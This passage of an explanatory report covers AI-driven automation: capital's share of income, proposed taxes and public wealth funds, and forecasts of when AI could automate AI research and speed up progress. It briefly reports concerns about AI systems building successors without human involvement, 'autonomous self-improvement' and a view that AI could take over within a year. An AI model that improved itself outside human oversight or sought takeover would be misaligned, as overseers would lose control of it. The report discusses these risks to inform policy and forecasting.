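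The Danish records end in December 2024, before companies used AI agents widely, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. They are still a reason to be cautious about the American result, because part of the gap there dates from the same period. Pay has barely changed in either study.

### Would owners of capital end up with almost everything?

Capital means everything productive other than labour, including machines, buildings and chips. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) argue that automation raises inequality partly by raising the incomes of capital owners, as well as skilled workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel extend this concern to an economy where machines can do all the work.

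Trammell and Patel build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because production required both workers and machines. Extra hammers are worth little without extra workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Full automation would end that correction, and people without capital could no longer catch up by saving from their wages.

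Wealth in America is already much less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, income scores 0.42 and wealth 0.75. The wealthiest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the shares that American households hold, while the bottom half own 1 per cent. Poorer families that own anything mostly own homes, which would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel think the score for income could reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63, in 2014.

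Differences in saving would then matter much more. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and have no income except the returns, of which one family saves 90 per cent and the other 50 per cent. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the first family is about 1.8 times as rich as the second after 30 years. If capital earns 20 per cent, it is about 8 times as rich.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but thinks Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case. The share could rise from 30 to 70 per cent and stop. For it to approach 100 per cent, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour income forever. In the second case, another machine must always be worth building, however many already exist. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of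 its value a year and savers want a return of 3 per cent, every new machine must earn at least 33 per cent a year.

That last obstacle may be weaker than it looks. Hardware loses value quickly because newer machines do more for the same money, which also makes it cheaper to add to the total. Albrecht's broader point is harder to answer, because an economy could spend decades with most income going to capital while people still earned wages. A policy designed for the end point could do harm during that time.

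### Countries and political power

Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades because they could import machines and methods that made their workers more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, investors would have less reason to build where labour is cheap and plentiful. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to depend mostly on how much capital per person they started with. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but not by much, because natural resources earn such a small share of income.

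A country without AI developers would benefit as a user, but its government might lose tax revenue. Suppose a company there replaces a $3 million payroll with a $1 million subscription to an American model. If the state taxes wages at 40 per cent and profits at 25 per cent, it loses $1.2 million and collects $0.5 million on the company's savings. The developer pays any tax on its profit elsewhere. The state recovers the difference only if the workers find new jobs or the company expands. Running an open-weight model on chips located in the country would keep more of the money there, though the country would still have to buy the chips.

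Automation could also weaken people's political power, which rests partly on workers' ability to strike and on governments' need for people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Trammell and Patel worry that a government with a robotic army could suppress a revolt without any popular support. They still think democracy could survive, partly because people no longer needed for production might be able to cause destruction. One reader replied that a government might respond to that threat by controlling its population more tightly. That seems at least as likely, so elections and laws that predate full automation look like a safer basis for power than the capacity for violence.

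The speed of the change would affect how well countries could adapt. Suppose AI takes over 30 per cent of jobs. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5 per cent of them retire each year. If the loss is spread over 30 years, it is 1 per cent of jobs a year, which employers could manage by not replacing everyone who retires. Over three years, it is 10 per cent a year, four times the retirement rate, so many people would lose jobs they expected to keep.

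Cunningham and colleagues add that laws and regulators would fall further behind in a fast acceleration, and that political elites might use a temporary increase in power to take control of institutions. Faster progress widens the gaps between developers, and it could also widen those between companies and governments, or between countries. In a slow acceleration, legislatures would have more time to respond.

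### Proposals for sharing the gains

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital. They accept that it would discourage saving and slow growth, and that owners could avoid it by investing elsewhere. Avoidance becomes a bigger problem as growth speeds up. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, investors who send all their new money to a low-tax country need about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. At 100 per cent, they need a year. A worldwide tax would prevent this, but every country would have to resist the temptation to undercut the others.

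Albrecht objects that workers would pay for the tax through lower wages, even if every country adopted it. Suppose savers invest only if they can keep a return of 5 per cent. With a 50 per cent tax, an investment has to earn 10 per cent before tax, so nobody builds a factory that would earn 7 per cent. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. This objection is strong while most people live on wages, but weaker under full automation, when people would have few wages to lose and could receive the tax revenue instead.

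Other taxes would do less to discourage saving. Trammell and Patel think large inheritances are a good target, because people care less about what their heirs receive than about what they can spend themselves. But governments would collect such a tax only about once a generation, and a fortune growing at 18 per cent a year increases more than a hundredfold in 30 years. A flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving at all, but the same people would keep ownership and the power that comes with it. Land can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but land and other natural resources earn too little to pay for much redistribution.

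*Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) recommends a tax-funded basic income if all income ends up going to owners of capital. This depends on a government being able to collect the taxes.

Another approach is to give the public a share of ownership. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers policy ideas for sharing prosperity. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes one of them, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, including people who own no investments. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger version, in which the government would own half of the major AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that his bill would tax the companies to build a fund that would pay dividends and finance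 housing and other public needs.

Cameron puts Sanders's proposed fund at $7 trillion (*Silicon Valley Socialism*, 2026). If it paid out 4 per cent a year, each American would get about $800, which could not replace a salary. Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the oil industry, which supplied the money for the funds in Norway and Alaska. Kimball argues that the plan would give the government major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail (*Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, 2026). Zuckerman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public investment as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits (*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026).

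A fund that owned only AI developers could also miss most of the gains. Its dividends would come from developers' profits, which would be small if competition passed the gains to users or a chip shortage passed them to chip owners. A fund that owned a broad range of companies would do better if the gains went to chip owners. If they went to users, the public would already be benefiting from low prices.

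According to The Decoder, OpenAI's other ideas include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. The company also wants governments to treat access to AI as a basic need, like literacy or electricity. Cheap access would spread the benefits of using AI to people who can't afford the best models, but it wouldn't replace the income of people who lose their jobs.

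Almost all of these schemes would share the gains within one country. An American fund would pay dividends to Americans, even if much of the profit came from foreign customers whose workers had lost their jobs. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become more valuable under full automation but is even less likely than a worldwide tax on capital.

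## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts fared

How long governments have to set up a wealth fund or agree on a tax depends on what AI does and when. Forecasters who seem to disagree about the date are often predicting different events. "RSI by 2028" could mean that AI can do AI research without people, that AI progress has become several times faster, or that the economy is growing explosively. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) similarly separates the claims that AI will soon improve itself, that this will quickly produce superintelligence (AI far better than any person at virtually all mental tasks), and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

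### When AI could do AI research without people

In a widely quoted forecast from May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement (*Automating AI Research*, Clark 2026). He put the chance of this by 2027 at 30 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

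Clark argued that AI research is mostly methodical engineering, in which people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it. AI was already good at much of this. On a test of reproducing published results, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. AI did less well at giving small models their final training, scoring 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for human researchers. Clark thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but might not need to. The event he described could therefore happen without any acceleration, since an uncreative system might build its successor more slowly than people would.

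After announcing its automated research intern in September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI will presumably decide what counts as an automated AI researcher.

METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Lifland and colleagues responded within a week. They forecast when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

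They used several methods, which gave different dates:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |

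These methods aren't independent, because they all rely heavily on data from Anthropic. The earliest date is also the least robust. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Keeping only the simulations that match that speedup therefore selects those in which automation moves unusually fast, which is a mistake if METR's estimate is too high. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a smaller, 1.2-fold speedup in May.

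The third method has a different weakness. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI's share of the work can rise that quickly while it takes over the easier tasks, then stall at those that are hardest to automate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His timeline is longer than that of Lifland and colleagues, but much closer to theirs than to the view that automated research is decades away.

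### Whether progress would then accelerate

In a survey published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting in other subjects, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

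The survey defined the event in terms of effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The event happens if effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The last period that could count begins in January 2027. Progress at twice the 2018–2024 average rate in 2027 and four times that rate in 2028 would be just enough.

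METR also asked what the forecasters would think if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' estimate rose only from 20 to 20.5 per cent. Both groups therefore thought that AI would probably not triple the pace even if it became better than people at substantial research projects. The experts put the chance above 50 per cent only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted that the pace would triple even then.

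Davidson and Houlden give a much higher figure, a 60 per cent chance that three years of progress would happen in one, but they assume that AI has already taken over all the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now considers it much more likely that full automation will come soon, and moderately more likely that progress will accelerate afterwards, though he thinks the latter "could still go either way".

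He considers each stage of the loop in turn. Better models seem to add much more research labour than he had thought. The evidence that this labour can speed up research without more chips is only slightly stronger, because a shortage of computing power might not matter until progress is several times faster than today. A given amount of research effort may also bring more progress than he had thought. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent speedup should raise their estimate of this last effect by more, unless hiring or the growth of experiment compute also sped up.

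Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks extra compute for experiments is a likely cause of the doubling. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling is weaker evidence about how much AI contributed, and progress would slow once the extra chips stopped arriving.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same report. If the overall pace of progress has doubled while training compute grew as before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and allowing for easy ideas running out sooner, she estimates that labour must have become about ten times as productive. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff report.

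Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson considers it an open question whether the acceleration will compound.

### From automated research to superintelligence and growth

Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything and able to automate all white-collar work. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

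Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often accept that AI research will be automated soon. Like Reed, they doubt that AI researchers could quickly get the data needed to master other fields, and METR's assessment provides no evidence on this question. The objection is sound, and it applies to any forecast that treats superintelligence as a later point on the same trend.

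Opinions about the effects on society differ even more. METR's 2025 survey covered four extreme events, among them a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The median expert gave each event a chance above 18 per cent, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do everything people can. Many superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

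One group had eight people and the other had ten, so one or two different participants could have changed the medians a lot. But forecasts of economic growth are just as far apart. Acemoglu expects AI to have almost no effect, while Bayesian Investor expects explosive growth by 2040.

### Why researchers read the same evidence differently

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, whether companies would release such systems, and the risks and remedies.

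Twenty of the 25 people named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models become excellent at programming and then gradually take over research. Researchers at the companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to get there, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could overcome. Fifteen people, on both sides of this disagreement, distinguished running experiments from coming up with good ideas for them, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

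Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot. Sceptics replied that believers choose to work at the companies, and that the companies also need to impress investors.

The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

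CSET's July 2025 workshop also ended without a consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Its report warns that new data may not settle the matter, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Suppose AI's share of a laboratory's research work rises from 26 to 80 per cent. Someone who thinks research is mostly engineering will conclude that full automation is close, while someone who thinks progress depends on a few difficult judgements will reply that those judgements are in the remaining 20 per cent. Both could have predicted the rise, so neither has a reason to change their mind.

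### Forecasts of learning on the job

Forecasts about continual learning have the same problem with definitions. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn as well as a person by 2032, and that December he expected this to take another five to ten years. Kokotajlo gave even odds on a solution to continual learning by the end of 2028, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying one in 2026.

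By December 2026, better notes and Cursor's live updates had arguably delivered the early form of continual learning that Patel expected that year, but they had not produced a model that learns a job the way a new employee does. Douglas's prediction has come true only if good notes count as a satisfying form of continual learning. It will be years before anyone can judge Patel's longer-term forecast.

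Patel's timeline for AI as a whole has shortened much more than this record would suggest. Early in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects automated researchers to develop whatever is missing. If he is right, forecasts of continual learning depend on forecasts of automated research, and errors in forecasting automated research would carry over.

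### How earlier forecasts fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

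| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
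| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress on both tests than most people did, so the typical forecast was even further off. He also gave only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem of this kind by December 2027. He and most other forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

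Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress in 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when each group expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median expert forecast was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. AI had reached three hours on this measure in April. If that figure kept doubling every four and a half months, roughly the 2025 pace for a related measure, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

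Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have let AI complete eight-hour tasks with 50 per cent success by that August. Progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. His forecast for 2026 was then too low. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

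*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest scenario to score. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. It put the largest AI company's revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. But Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 110 times those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. Todd and Naam can both be right, because the scenario did well on revenue and the general pace of events but badly on how long AI can work unaided on a company's messy problems.

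The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have also moved back and forth. The team wrote about 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, though their medians were somewhat later. In April 2025, one of Lifland's models in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave a median date of 2027 for a superhuman programmer. An updated version in May gave 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2052. By December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had made the median for fully automated coding three to five years later, mostly because the group had improved its model and partly because of new evidence. Eleven months later, the group was again forecasting superhuman AI research in 2027.

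### Why past underestimates don't settle the question

Forecasts can be too low year after year even when progress is not accelerating, so past underestimates don't show that people who doubt an explosion will be wrong again. If forecasters expect a score to rise by 10 points a year and it rises by a steady 20, their forecast will be 10 points too low after one year and 30 after three.

Todd explains many of his own errors this way. Early in 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent as a small step, when on the usual curve it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration,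 so steady progress does not explain all his errors.

The many misses are also weaker evidence than they seem. Forecasters who all assumed the slower trend repeated the same mistake on every test they were asked about, and none of the tests covered a period when AI did all the research. If chips limit the loop only at several times today's pace, as Davidson thinks possible, no forecast made so far could have revealed that limit.

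Forecasters who do well on one subject may not do well on another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives the example of Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted that chatbots would become agents and how large the largest training run of 2024 would be, but got most of its political and cultural predictions wrong. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more from now on, so the best forecasters of benchmark scores may have little advantage in predicting whether a government will stop a data centre or whether hospitals will use a new model.

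The record of earlier forecasts is good evidence against dismissing short timelines as hype, but much weaker evidence for any particular date, because small differences in the rate of acceleration move the date by years.

### Measurements that would separate the outcomes

The pace of progress alone would be a poor early warning. Chan and colleagues calculated that the pace could rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation. In the simple equation for automated research, most of that rise comes in the last six months. The pace is 1.8 times its starting value after nine months, 2.5 times after a year and 10 times after 18 months. For most of that time, a laboratory that had made a one-off improvement in its methods could show a similar rise.

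The figures on efficiency and research spending that Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish would help to distinguish the two. If efficiency sped up while staff and experiment compute grew no faster than before, AI would be the likely cause. If experiment compute had sped up too, Tadepalli's explanation would become more plausible. Each outcome would leave different signs:

| Outcome | What to look for |
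|---|---|
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Efficiency keeps speeding up even when a laboratory's staff and chips stop growing |
| A one-off jump | The pace rises once, then stays level as models improve |
| Progress confined to narrow capabilities | Scores on checkable tests pull further away from success at ordinary company work |
| Faster economic growth | Output per hour speeds up at firms outside the AI industry |
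| One developer pulling away | The gap in months between laboratories' best internal models widens |
| Successful continual learning | A model gets better at one job over months, and stays better when someone deletes its notes |

Several of these signs are hard to measure. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to test as they improve. The 12-hour estimate that changed Cotra's mind had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR's survey suggests that longer tasks would be worth the expense, since the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of an acceleration would come within three percentage points of each other if AI succeeded at month-long projects.

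CSET's report notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, and recommends carefully designed transparency rules. Almost all the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency measures, but they were split on "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One forecaster among them said that a precise threshold, such as a test score, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while a ban on "autonomous self-improvement" addresses the danger but doesn't specify what to measure.
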